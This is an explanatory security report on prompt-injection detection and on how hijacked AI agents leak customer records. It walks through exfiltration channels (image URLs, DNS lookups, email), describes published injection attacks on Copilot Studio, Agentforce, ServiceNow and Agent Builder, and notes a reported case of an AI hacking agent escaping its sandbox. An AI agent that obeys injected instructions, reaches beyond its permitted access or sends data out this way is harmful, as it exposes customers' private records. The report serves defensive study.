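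Words such as "ignore" and "override" are common in attacks and fairly rare in ordinary questions, so a detector can score well in training by reacting to the words themselves. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors, demonstrates this with a model simple enough to inspect. It calculates

P(injection) = σ(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)

where xᵢ measures how prominent word i is in the message, wᵢ is the weight the detector has learned for that word, b is a constant and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Override terms have large positive weights, and they push up the score whatever the rest of the sentence is about. A question asking why such a phrase is risky in a legal research tool scored 0.72. A request for help with writing a system prompt that resists attack scored 0.85, although its author was trying to improve security.

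Of 872 difficult but harmless prompts from outside sources, 198 (22.7%) contained override terms. The more complex detectors in *PIDS-Bench* also flagged too many harmless prompts, though their inner workings are harder to interpret.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that inserting a single trigger word into a harmless text raised refusals by 40–50%, while inserting a comparable neutral word did not. This happened both in separate filters and in models trained to resist injections. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports a small test in which one defence-trained model refused about 70% of 61 harmless texts, including a passage from a software manual on how to ignore spaces when comparing two files.

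False alarms vary widely between filters. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests of general safety filters on NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain trigger words. One filter, Granite, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Another, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. Better training can evidently stop a filter from reacting to trigger words alone, although a filter that never flagged anything would also get a perfect score on this test.

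To catch indirect injections, a detector must check both customers' messages and the results of the assistant's tools, which in the shop are mostly customer records. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a detector called ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 66.9% of harmless results on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests by looking things up in a database. Another detector, Horizon-Labs, flagged 0.7% of those results. Across all the detectors, the share of harmless tool results flagged ranged from zero to over 90%, and performance on ordinary text did not predict it.

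A shop that tested ProtectAI v2 on its email archive would expect about one false alarm in 80 emails. But if its lookup results resembled those in τ-bench, the detector would flag two out of three, and the assistant would be almost useless.

### How many alarms would the shop get?

Even a good detector has trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the shop's 20,000 daily chats is hostile, though the real share will differ between companies. Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest chats, which is considerably better than the chatbot classifier did.

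On an average day there are 2 hostile chats and 19,998 honest ones. The detector catches 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 attacks and flags 0.01 × 19,998, or about 200, honest customers. The probability that any given alarm is a real attack is

P(attack | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.009

or a little under 1%. The detector also misses 0.1 attacks a day, which adds up to about 36 a year.

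| Detector | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Attacks missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, false alarms 1% | 1.9 | 200 | 36 |
| Catches 99.4%, false alarms 1% | 2.0 | 200 | 4 |
| Catches 72%, false alarms 5.1% | 1.4 | 1,020 | 200 |

The middle row uses the detection rate of the contest's LLM judge with an assumed 1% false-alarm rate, and the last row uses the figures for the chatbot classifier. Better detection sharply reduces missed attacks but not false alarms, because almost all of the shop's chats are honest. For half of its alarms to be real, the 95% detector could flag only about 1 in 10,500 honest chats. A test on a few hundred harmless messages can't show whether a detector's false-alarm rate is that low.

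For the same reason, accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of the shop's chats correctly. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) makes the same point about the email contest, where full successes were 0.81% of first-phase submissions and 0.34% of second-phase ones. A program that always predicted failure would have been right more than 99% of the time.

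If the shop blocks every flagged chat, 200 false alarms a day turn away 73,000 honest customers a year. If an employee instead spends two minutes reviewing each alarm, the work takes more than six and a half hours a day and finds about two attacks. By then, a real attacker in a live chat would already have an answer, unless the assistant held its reply until someone had checked.

### Is a detector still worth having?

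A filter is probably still worth using, provided the shop doesn't depend on it. Simple detectors add little delay. In *A Layered Security Framework*, pattern matching took a median of 2 milliseconds and the classifier 18, while a model typically needs 300 to 2,000 milliseconds to write its reply. An LLM judge costs more because it runs a second model on every message, but the contest suggests that it is a real improvement over simple detectors.

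Detectors also stop crude attempts. Plenty of people will paste the textbook phrase into a chat window to see what happens, and even the shop's original filter would stop them. More serious attackers have to work harder. Contest teams that eventually beat the text classifier failed an average of 89 times first, and those that beat the LLM judge failed an average of 506 times. At the level where the attacker had to steal a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried beat the text classifier, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences together. These results are for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and in the second phase nobody got past all the defences on it.

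These failed attempts leave traces, which may be the best reason to keep a detector. When 99% of alarms are false, a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack, but thirty from the same visitor in an hour are much stronger evidence. The chatbot framework therefore logs each alarm and alerts staff when one session sets off several, or when the share of sessions with alarms rises clearly above normal. If an organised campaign made 1 in 100 of the shop's chats hostile, the 95% detector would catch 190 attacks a day and raise 198 false alarms, so about half its alarms would be real. Staff can also add confirmed attacks and confirmed false alarms to the training data, as the framework does every month.

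A log is most useful if the shop uses alarms to decide what to examine and blocks only the clearest cases. The framework allows this because it can flag a message and let it through, remove the suspicious part or reject the message, depending on the confidence of the match. An attack that gets past the filter still works only if the model follows the injected instructions, and it may well not.

No detector, however good, can identify every attack from its wording alone. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that future detectors should also check whom an instruction addresses, whether the action fits the task, and whether the user asked for it. These checks could help with an instruction hidden in a support ticket, since the employee who wanted a summary never asked the assistant to email anyone. They would do little to stop the visitor who asks for his neighbour's address, because he is the user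 and his request fits the assistant's job. An honest customer could send exactly the same message about her own parcel, and the shop can tell the two apart only by using its records of who is logged in.

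## Which customer records can a hijacked assistant reach, and how do they get out?

Even an attacker who fully controls what the shop's assistant writes can't make it reveal a record it has no way to obtain. A model's reply can draw on its training, its context and whatever its tools return. The shop rents a general-purpose model from a vendor that never had the customer list, so customer records can come only from the context or the tools. If the shop had trained a model on old support chats, training would be a source too. David C suggests judging the worst case by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the tools.

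By that measure, an assistant that has no tools and only a returns policy in its context puts no customers at risk. It may still give a made-up customer list to a visitor who demands one.

### Invented records

A screenshot of an assistant listing customers and their addresses is weak evidence of a breach, because the model may have made them up. A model writes likely continuations of text, and a likely continuation of a request for ten customers with their addresses is ten names with addresses. Developers train models to say when they have no access to such records, and models often do, but an injection that pushes a model to comply can also push it to invent a list, which may look exactly like a page from a CRM.

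The log of tool calls is the best evidence of whether the model invented the list. If the lookup never ran and nobody had put customer data in the context, the model made the list up. The investigator can only establish this if the shop kept the right logs. David C recommends recording tool use, calls to other systems and potentially the model's full input and output.

Without logs, the investigator has to compare the list with the CRM. A matching name proves very little, because 200,000 customers might include 20 called Sarah Jones. A name and order number that match the same customer are much stronger evidence. If those 20 women have placed five orders each and order numbers have eight digits, a random number has a 100 in 100,000,000 chance of belonging to one of them, or one in a million. Models don't choose numbers quite at random, but several such matches would show that the list contains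 real customer records. The investigator should check every row, because a model that found four real customers may invent six more to reach the ten it was asked for.

A shop can also prepare by planting canaries, fictional records containing a string that nobody could guess. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) used this method to test whether agents would misuse their tools. An attack counted as successful only if the model attempted a forbidden tool call or produced the exact canary string, a freshly generated code with about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

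A canary in a reply proves that the assistant reached that record, but other records can leak without a canary among them. If someone stole a random 1% of the shop's records, a single canary would be among them only 1% of the time. With 500 canaries, the chance that at least one would be among them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%.

### The confused deputy

The idea of a confused deputy comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about the company's compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing file.

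Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user had learned the name of the billing file and gave that name. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, found that it was, and let it overwrite the billing information.

Hardy concluded that the compiler could be misused without anyone persuading it because it "serves two masters". It had one set of permissions from the company and another from the user, but no way to specify which set applied to a particular file. He considered making the compiler refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

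He preferred a capability, which is a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the user would have handed over a capability for his output file. The user could not have done the same for the billing file because he had no capability for it.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, apply the same idea to agents. They write R for the set of permissions in a system, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. A confused deputy is possible wherever the user lacks a permission that the agent has:

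(user, record) ∉ R and (agent, record) ∈ R

In the shop's careless design, this is true of every visitor and nearly every record.

### A shared service account

Suppose the shop's developers want to help customers who have lost their order numbers. They replace the single-record lookup with a search that accepts a partial name or a town. The search runs through a service account, a login that belongs to the software and can read the whole CRM. It returns up to 100 records a call, and the software allows 20 calls a chat. One hijacked chat can therefore expose

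100 × 20 = 2,000 records

or 1% of the database. The old lookup would have exposed at most 20, and the attacker would have had to guess an order number or email address for each.

If 2% of attempts succeed and each success returns 2,000 records, an attacker gets an average of 40 records per attempt. He could copy the whole database in about 5,000 attempts, a quarter of the shop's daily chats, if he never fetched the same record twice. In practice he might get less, because 2,000 records at roughly 50 tokens each come to 100,000 tokens, and the model may stop long before it has output them all in the chat. An investigator would need to count the records that the search returned separately from those that left the system.

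OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes almost exactly this fault, in which a tool meant to serve one user connects to other systems through a privileged account that can reach everyone's data. OWASP ranked excessive agency sixth in its 2025 list, and SC Media reported that it rose to third in the 2026 edition. Records can also leak without an attacker, because a model that misreads or invents an order number can fetch a stranger's record through the same account and give it to an honest customer.

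Shared access is easy to set up by accident. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an agent's maker can connect a tool with their own login. Microsoft warns that the agent then uses the maker's credentials no matter who is chatting with it, which could expose too much data.

Popular programming toolkits don't catch the mistake by default. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All three let the developer choose which tools an agent has, but unless the developer adds a check, none verifies that a specific call and its values are allowed. They may reject an order number that contains letters, but they accept a correctly formatted number that belongs to someone else. In one test, a simulated hijacked model sent a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an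 attacker's account, and LangChain's standard code carried out the change on a mock payment system.

### A lookup fixed to the logged-in customer

In the other design, the customer logs in before the chat starts, and the shop's server stores her customer number in the login session. The lookup tool has no field for a name, email address or customer number. When the model calls the tool, the server adds the number from the session, and the database returns only her record.

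The attacker can still hijack this assistant. He can get it to ignore the privacy rule, say it will give him every address in the database and call the lookup 20 times, but every call returns his own record. The visitor who says he is collecting a parcel for his neighbour also gets only his own address. The model controls neither the choice of record nor the permission to read it. Both come from the same source, as with Hardy's capability.

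Commercial products offer versions of this. Copilot Studio has a setting in which the user signs in and the tool works with that customer's data access, according to Microsoft. Another Microsoft toolkit gives an agent only the overlap between two sets of permissions:

P(effective) = P(agent) ∩ P(user)

According to Microsoft's documentation, this rule prevents an agent from reading an item that its user isn't allowed to read, even if the agent itself has permission.

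The protection depends on how secure the login is. destinationCRM's *AI in CRM* describes a flaw called BodySnatcher, which let an attacker pass as a supervisor with only an email address and a shared key that never changed.

Other people's data can also enter the context without going through the lookup. The shop's policy search might index old tickets with customers' names still in them. An assistant with long-term memory might store details from one customer's chat and retrieve them in another's. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a private budget that an agent reads for one user and later includes in a reply to someone else.

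### When an employee's agent reads a hostile ticket

The shop's employees have their own agent, which summarises tickets and looks up the customers who wrote them. It works with the permissions of whoever is using it. Salesforce's employee agents are likewise logged in as the person they are helping, so a manager and a junior colleague can use the same agent and see different amounts of data. Salesforce says this ensures that the agent won't violate security and trust boundaries.

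That claim is fair for a nosy employee but not for a hostile ticket, where the employee is the victim. When the agent follows an instruction in the ticket and searches for other customers, the CRM checks whether the employee may see their records. She may, so every permission check passes. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading web pages, distinguishes this from Hardy's case. Hardy's compiler confused which master it was serving, whereas the agent serves only the employee but mistakes what she intended.

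The same arithmetic works for both kinds of attack. If A is the number of records that the login allows, r the records per call and c the calls per session, one hijack exposes at most

N = min(A, r × c)

The table assumes the same limits of 100 records and 20 calls throughout, and a trainee who handles 500 customers in one region.

| Assistant or agent | Records the login allows | Most that one hijack exposes |
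|---|---|---|
| Customer chat, shared service account | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Customer chat, lookup fixed to the login | 1 | 1, the attacker's own |
| Trainee's agent reading a hostile ticket | 500 | 500 |
| Manager's agent reading a hostile ticket | 200,000 | 2,000 |

Using the employee's own login can be worse than using a separate account. Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, says in its documentation that an agent run by an executive may inherit all of the executive's access when the task needs only part of it. A separate account limited to the tickets in one queue would expose fewer records, but the customer chat was dangerous because its separate account had access to everything.

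An agent can also reach data and tools through other agents that accept its requests. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test on ServiceNow's platform in which a malicious ticket led one agent to enlist others that could read customer records and send email.

### The routes out

The author of a hostile ticket can't see the employee's screen, so he needs an outbound channel that ends somewhere he can look.

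| Outbound channel | Who sees the data | What the employee may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | The person chatting | The whole reply |
| Email or messaging tool | The recipient that the model names | A message in the sent folder |
| Web request made by a tool | Whoever runs the server it contacts | Usually nothing |
| Link in the reply | Whoever runs the linked site, once somebody clicks | An odd-looking link |
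| Image that the interface loads | Whoever runs the image's server, as soon as the reply appears | Perhaps a broken image |
| Lookup of a website's name | Whoever runs the name server for that site | Nothing |
| Shared file, ticket comment or CRM field | Everyone who can open it | A changed entry, if she checks |
| Long-term memory | A later user whose chat draws on it | Nothing at the time |

Several of these work because a web address can contain data as well as a destination. A server normally records every address a browser requests, so if the model writes a customer's details into the address of an image, those details reach the server's owner even if no such image exists.

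Name lookups are a less obvious way for records to get out. Before a computer can contact a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address through the internet's Domain Name System (DNS). The lookup can reach a name server run by the site's owner, along with any data included in the name. This may happen even if a firewall then blocks the connection to the site. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) covers a set of flaws that researchers used to take CRM data out of Salesforce agents through DNS.

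The channels differ in how much data they can carry. An email can hold thousands of records, whereas a DNS name is limited to 253 characters. At 100 characters a record, sending 2,000 records would take about a thousand DNS lookups, which should look unusual in a network log.

*Silent Egress* stresses that an agent can send data out through a tool call and then write an ordinary reply. A shop that reviews only its assistants' replies would find a good summary of the open tickets and no sign of the leak, because the evidence is in the tool calls and network traffic.

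### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three conditions for this kind of theft: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. When all three hold, he argued, an attacker can easily trick the agent into fetching the data and sending it out. Willison listed well over a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated the attack. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel.

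The employee's agent fits this description. It has private data from the CRM, untrusted content from the tickets and, if it can email any address, a way to send the data out. Removing any one of these stops the theft. The agent would have no customer records to steal without the CRM, and the attacker couldn't give it instructions without strangers' tickets. If the agent had no outbound channel, the records would get no further than the employee's screen.

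Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule that allows an agent to work unsupervised only if it has at most two of three properties in a session. The first two are much like Willison's, but the third covers changing things as well as communicating externally. The addition is sensible, since a ticket that gets an agent to delete 2,000 records or issue refunds does serious damage even if no data leaves.

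The trifecta is a less reliable guide to risk when the attacker is the person chatting. Suppose the customer chat with the shared service account has no email tool, can't make web requests and doesn't display links or images. The attacker types his request, the search returns 2,000 strangers' records, and the assistant shows them to him in the chat, so he doesn't need a separate way to send data out.

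The chat reply could itself count as external communication, since it goes to someone outside the company. But then every public assistant that can read private data has all three ingredients of the trifecta, and the shop can't remove the reply without removing the assistant. The trifecta still describes the attack, but it is much less useful as advice. Willison didn't set out to cover this case, since he was writing for people whose own data is at risk from third parties.

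Meta's rule has a similar gap. One of its examples is a public travel assistant that reads web pages and has a user's private information. Meta makes it acceptable by requiring a human to confirm its actions and restricting the web addresses it can visit. If the same assistant could search every traveller's bookings, those safeguards would not stop it from revealing the bookings in the chat. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover excessive privileges and can't replace the older principle of giving a program only the access it needs.

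The permissions in Siu and colleagues' notation suggest a test that covers both kinds of attack. A leak occurs when a record reaches someone who may not see it:

(reader, record) ∉ R

The question for each outbound channel, including the reply, is then who reads it and which records could be in it.

| Case | Other people's records within reach | Outbound channel besides the reply | Can the attacker read them? |
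|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker in the chat, shared account | Yes | No | Yes, in the reply |
| Attacker in the chat, lookup fixed to the login | No | Yes or no | No |
| Hostile ticket, employee's agent | Yes | No | No, only the employee can |
| Hostile ticket, employee's agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The attacker's text reaches the model in every row. For the customer chat, the outcome depends on whose records the assistant can reach, and closing the other channels doesn't help. Those channels do determine the outcome for the employee's agent.

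The channels through which records leak can be hard to spot. AI support agents often draft replies to tickets for employees to approve. If an attacker's ticket gets the agent to include another customer's address in the draft, and the employee sends it without reading it closely, the address goes to the attacker.

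## What has happened in real customer-record systems?

Between July 2025 and September 2026, security researchers published at least seven demonstrations in which an outsider's text made a business agent hand over company records, usually from a CRM. The agents ran on products from Microsoft, Salesforce, ServiceNow and OpenAI that companies use for sales and support. All seven were indirect injections that reached the agent through an email, a web form or a support ticket.

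The researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so alarming results help their employers sell it. The vendors' replies are a useful check on those results. Vendors disputed whose fault the leaks were and whether they counted as flaws, but not that the attacks worked.

### An inbox and a sales form

The consulting firm McKinsey used Copilot Studio to build a customer-service agent that read incoming emails, looked up any missing customer details and forwarded each request to the right employee. Microsoft presented the agent as a showcase for Copilot Studio. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, built a simplified copy of the agent, connected it to Salesforce and attacked it.

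The copy started work whenever an email arrived, whoever had sent it. The researchers had already learned the names of its files and tools by emailing it in an earlier test. They then emailed it to ask for the contents of one file, which listed the employee responsible for each customer account, and it sent the whole file to an outside address they had specified. When they sent a second email asking for the customer accounts in Salesforce, it ran its lookup tool and sent those too. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because no employee had to click on or approve anything.

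Sharbat says the attack took the entire CRM, but the CRM was a small test database. The email contained dozens of records, as many as would fit, and Sharbat estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time. At 100 records an email, an attacker would need at least 2,000 emails to copy the shop's 200,000 customers. A script could send that many overnight if nobody noticed the heavy traffic.

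Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. It rated the problem critical and paid Zenity an $8,000 reward. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a detector that now caught these particular emails, and Sharbat expected other wordings to get through. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) is a helpful second opinion because its author, who considers many security researchers' reports overhyped, still found this one sobering.

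The next case, ForcedLeak, involved Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Many companies that use Salesforce have a website contact form that anyone can fill in, and each entry is saved in the CRM as a lead (a possible customer). Noma Security, another company that sells AI security, found that text entered in such a form could take control of an agent that later read the lead.

Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, describes the attack. The attacker submits the form with instructions in the description field. Later, an employee asks the agent an ordinary question about that lead. The agent answers but also follows the attacker's instructions, searching the CRM for information about other leads and adding an image to its reply. The image's address carries the data to the attacker's server.

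The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025). Such scores reflect how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do, not whether anyone has exploited it.

Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. On 25 August, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* announced changes to the confirmation settings for several agent actions, including cancelling an order, to reduce the risk from prompt injection. On 8 September, the company began blocking agents from sending output to any web address outside a trusted list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reported that Salesforce also fixed a weakness in its existing address checks. Noma published its findings on 25 September. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed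 CRM Data* relayed advice that customers search their existing leads for unusual submissions, because hostile text could have been in the CRM for months.

### Agents that pass work to one another

Zenity and Noma each attacked a single agent. Two other tests involved groups of agents, and in both, the agent that first read the hostile text was fairly harmless.

The first was the ServiceNow test in which a malicious ticket led one agent to enlist others. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets, and its agents can find one another and split a task. Aaron Costello, who led security research at AppOmni, a business-software security company, found that they could do this by default. Agents on the same chat channel automatically belonged to one team, and each could call on the rest, often without the customer's staff realising it.

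Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents for an administrator's use. One read and summarised tickets. The other could read, create and change records in any of the tables that hold tickets and similar tasks. He then created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but not read anybody else's. That user submitted a ticket and wrote in its description that the work required copying the contents of another, confidential ticket.

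When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the new ticket, that agent enlisted the second. ServiceNow's agents normally act with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, so the second agent had the administrator's permissions. It read the confidential ticket and pasted the contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. Costello also got data out by email where the system could send it, and in other tests he got an agent to make the attacker an administrator. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

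The main demonstration exposed a ticket rather than a customer file. Costello points out that the possible damage depends on which tools the team's agents have, so a team with a customer lookup tool would expose customer records.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation to make the settings clearer. The Hacker News (2025) quoted him in November as calling this alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow has a point, since no permission check failed and its customers can put agents in separate teams or require an employee to approve each action. But the settings that allowed this were the defaults, and few administrators would expect a junior user's ticket to make an agent act with their access.

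PromptArmor, which monitors its clients' third-party AI products, tested OpenAI's Agent Builder the week after its release. Agent Builder lets people assemble a chain of agents with little or no programming. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* describes a chain of three agents that handles sales enquiries. The first agent reads entries from an online form, and the second fetches the past week's new leads and contacts from Salesforce. The third receives both sets of information, emails promising prospects and adds them to the CRM.

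The researchers filled in the form, posing as a business partner who had signed a confidentiality agreement and needed information to complete a deal. The third agent replied with an email containing the Salesforce contacts. The second agent searched the CRM every time the chain ran, so the researchers didn't have to make an agent do it. But that agent fetched only recent records, which limited what they could take.

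PromptArmor then added OpenAI's optional "guardrail", an LLM judge, just before the third agent. They set it to stop the chain if it was at least 70% confident of an attack, but the guardrail let the form entry through.

They also found that the first agent, in the reasoning it wrote before answering, had identified the entry as an attempt at manipulation and decided not to act on it. It then passed the text on word for word, because its job was to pass on form entries. One agent's resistance to injection may therefore not protect the other agents in the system, and companies that test their agents one at a time could miss this.

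OpenAI had already published precautions against the problem, including having a person approve actions, using recent models, turning on the guardrail and restricting the format of data passed between agents. PromptArmor objects that this leaves the problem to salespeople who may never have heard of prompt injection. The test chain did not follow the first precaution, since nobody approved the email. PromptArmor responds that it has seen companies build such chains without approval steps, and that people build them to avoid doing the work themselves.

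An attacker may not need a form or a ticket. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025) described a direct injection against a travel-booking agent that Tenable had built for the test. Plain requests in the chat got the agent to reveal other customers' card details, and the researchers also booked a trip for $0. This case closely resembles the shop's chat with a shared service account.

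### Three more leaks in 2026

In April 2026, Capsule Security published two attacks together, one on Microsoft's agents and one on Salesforce's. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) gives details of both.

Capsule named the Microsoft attack ShareLeak. The attacker put the text in an ordinary field, such as the comments box, of a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and data within a company. A Copilot Studio agent that processed the form treated the text as instructions from its operator. The agent could read connected SharePoint lists containing customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and it emailed these details to the attacker. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the activity as suspicious but did not stop the email.

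Capsule reported ShareLeak in November 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026, according to Claw Times. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It also entered the flaw in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity of 7.5. The entry, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), is dated 22 January.

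The Salesforce attack, PipeLeak, used the same kind of public sales form as ForcedLeak. When an employee later asked an Agentforce agent to review the lead, the agent treated the attacker's text in the form as part of the task. It called a function that retrieves lead information and emailed the results to the attacker. Capsule showed that one form entry could extract leads in bulk.

Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific", because customers could have required an employee to approve the agent's emails. Capsule replied that an agent that needs approval for everything is hardly autonomous, and that the default settings should have been safer. Salesforce seems to have accepted at least part of this, since Claw Times reports that it now considers PipeLeak fixed and requires confirmation for emails by default. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft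 and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) also describes both flaws as patched.

On 24 September 2026, Zenity published SalesBleed, the set of Agentforce flaws that allowed data to leave through DNS. The attacker's text again entered through the public sales form and took effect when an agent routinely processed the lead. The demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Zenity said the text could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. Zenity had reported the flaws in June, and Salesforce finished fixing them on 18 August.

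SalesBleed bypassed the trusted-address control that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak. Within a year, three research teams had put hostile text into the same type of form and extracted CRM data, one through an image, one through an email and one through a DNS lookup. Salesforce dealt with each route after somebody reported it. Those fixes were worthwhile, but strangers could still write in the form and agents still read what they wrote, so the next team only had to find another way to get data out.

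### What the attacks had in common

| Case | Where the text entered | What the agent could reach | How the data left | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's Copilot Studio copy | Email | A staff file and Salesforce accounts | Email | Microsoft fixed it and paid a reward |
| ForcedLeak | Public sales form | CRM leads | Image request | Salesforce restricted web addresses |
| AppOmni's ServiceNow test | Support ticket | Tickets open to an administrator | The attacker's own ticket, or email | ServiceNow called it intended and clarified its documentation |
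| PromptArmor's Agent Builder test | Online form | A week's new Salesforce leads and contacts | Email | OpenAI recommended precautions |
| ShareLeak | SharePoint form | Lists of customers' contact details | Email | Microsoft fixed it |
| PipeLeak | Public sales form | CRM leads | Email | Salesforce blamed configuration, then changed the default |
| SalesBleed | Public sales form | Accounts, contacts and deals | DNS lookup | Salesforce fixed its address control |

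Five of the seven attacks began with an entry in an online form. Companies publish these forms so that strangers can write to them, and many send the entries straight to the CRM. An attacker doesn't need a password or an inside contact, and his entry arrives in the same queue as everyone else's. All seven agents had the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out.

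Data most often left the system by email. Email is also the hardest route to block without making the product less useful, because a sales agent that can't write to new addresses can't contact new prospects. A company can block images from unknown websites with much less disruption to its staff.

The attacks varied more in wording. CSO Online and Infosecurity Magazine describe the effects of PipeLeak and SalesBleed rather than the way the texts were phrased, which leaves five to compare. Two of the five tried openly to replace the agent's instructions. Zenity's email claimed to correct them, and the ShareLeak text passed itself off as coming from the operator. The other three made no attempt to cancel anything:

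- ForcedLeak was a short list of ordinary questions followed by a request for an image, as the copy in Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, shows.
- AppOmni's ticket described an extra step in the task.
- PromptArmor's form entry was a request from a supposed business partner.

Five cases are too few to estimate how often real attackers would use an override phrase, especially since researchers choose wording to illustrate their point. But the shop's phrase filter would have missed even Zenity's email, which replaced the agent's instructions without using the textbook phrase.

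The vendors that issued fixes did so between six weeks and about three months after the first report. The fix for ForcedLeak took 42 days, and the fix for Zenity's first attack took 62. Customers were unknowingly using a product with a serious flaw during that time and for some time before the report, and a criminal could have found the flaw first.

### Have criminals stolen records this way?

Researchers can publish a demonstration without anyone losing data. Zenity attacked a copy of McKinsey's agent, and AppOmni, PromptArmor and Tenable built their own targets. The vendors have said little about whether criminals have used the same methods against real companies.

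The Register (2025) asked Salesforce whether anyone had abused ForcedLeak to obtain sensitive data. Salesforce said it had fixed the flaw but declined to answer the question. Its refusal isn't much evidence either way, since companies often decline to discuss such things.

Microsoft was more forthcoming about ShareLeak and listed it as "Not Exploited", according to STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The same page uses a standard forecasting system to give the flaw a 1.4% chance of exploitation within 30 days. That is higher than the figure for about 70% of known vulnerabilities, most of which nobody ever exploits. Microsoft's listing is reassuring, but it can cover only what Microsoft knew. An agent may email customers hundreds of times a day, and an email that sends customer details to an attacker leaves much the same trace.

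Several recent thefts of personal data did involve AI agents, and they are easy to confuse with prompt injection:

| Case | What happened | Role of the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Card thefts, reported September 2026 | One person attacked more than 100 targets, broke into 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records | The thief's tool |
| Spanish breach, reported September 2026 | An agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data | The suspected intruder |
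| WorkOS, October 2026 | An agent copied customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool | An intruder that nobody had sent |

The figures for the card thefts come from *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Spain's data-protection authority is investigating the second case, which *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes as a possible milestone for autonomous attacks. In all three cases, an agent got into a company's systems from outside, whereas a prompt injection uses the victim's own agent, which already has permission to read the records.

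WorkOS sells tools to software developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), a security researcher told the company that an AI hacking tool called ARTEX had escaped the isolated environment where he was testing it and reached WorkOS by itself. The company found four security gaps that had let ARTEX in.

The first confirmed access was on 25 October. WorkOS noticed on 30 October, when the agent copied records in bulk and the number of CRM queries became unusually high. A careful injection might not cause such a rise. If a hostile ticket got the shop's employee agent to run one extra search and send out 100 records, that search would not stand out among the thousands of legitimate searches the agent runs.

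Publicly confirmed thefts of customer records by prompt injection are much harder to find than these break-ins, but such a theft could easily go unrecognised. A stolen customer list looks the same whether the thief used an injection or a stolen password, and a company that finds its list for sale would probably check for stolen passwords first. Without logs of its agents' tool calls, it might never find the cause.

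### Why are there so few recorded incidents?

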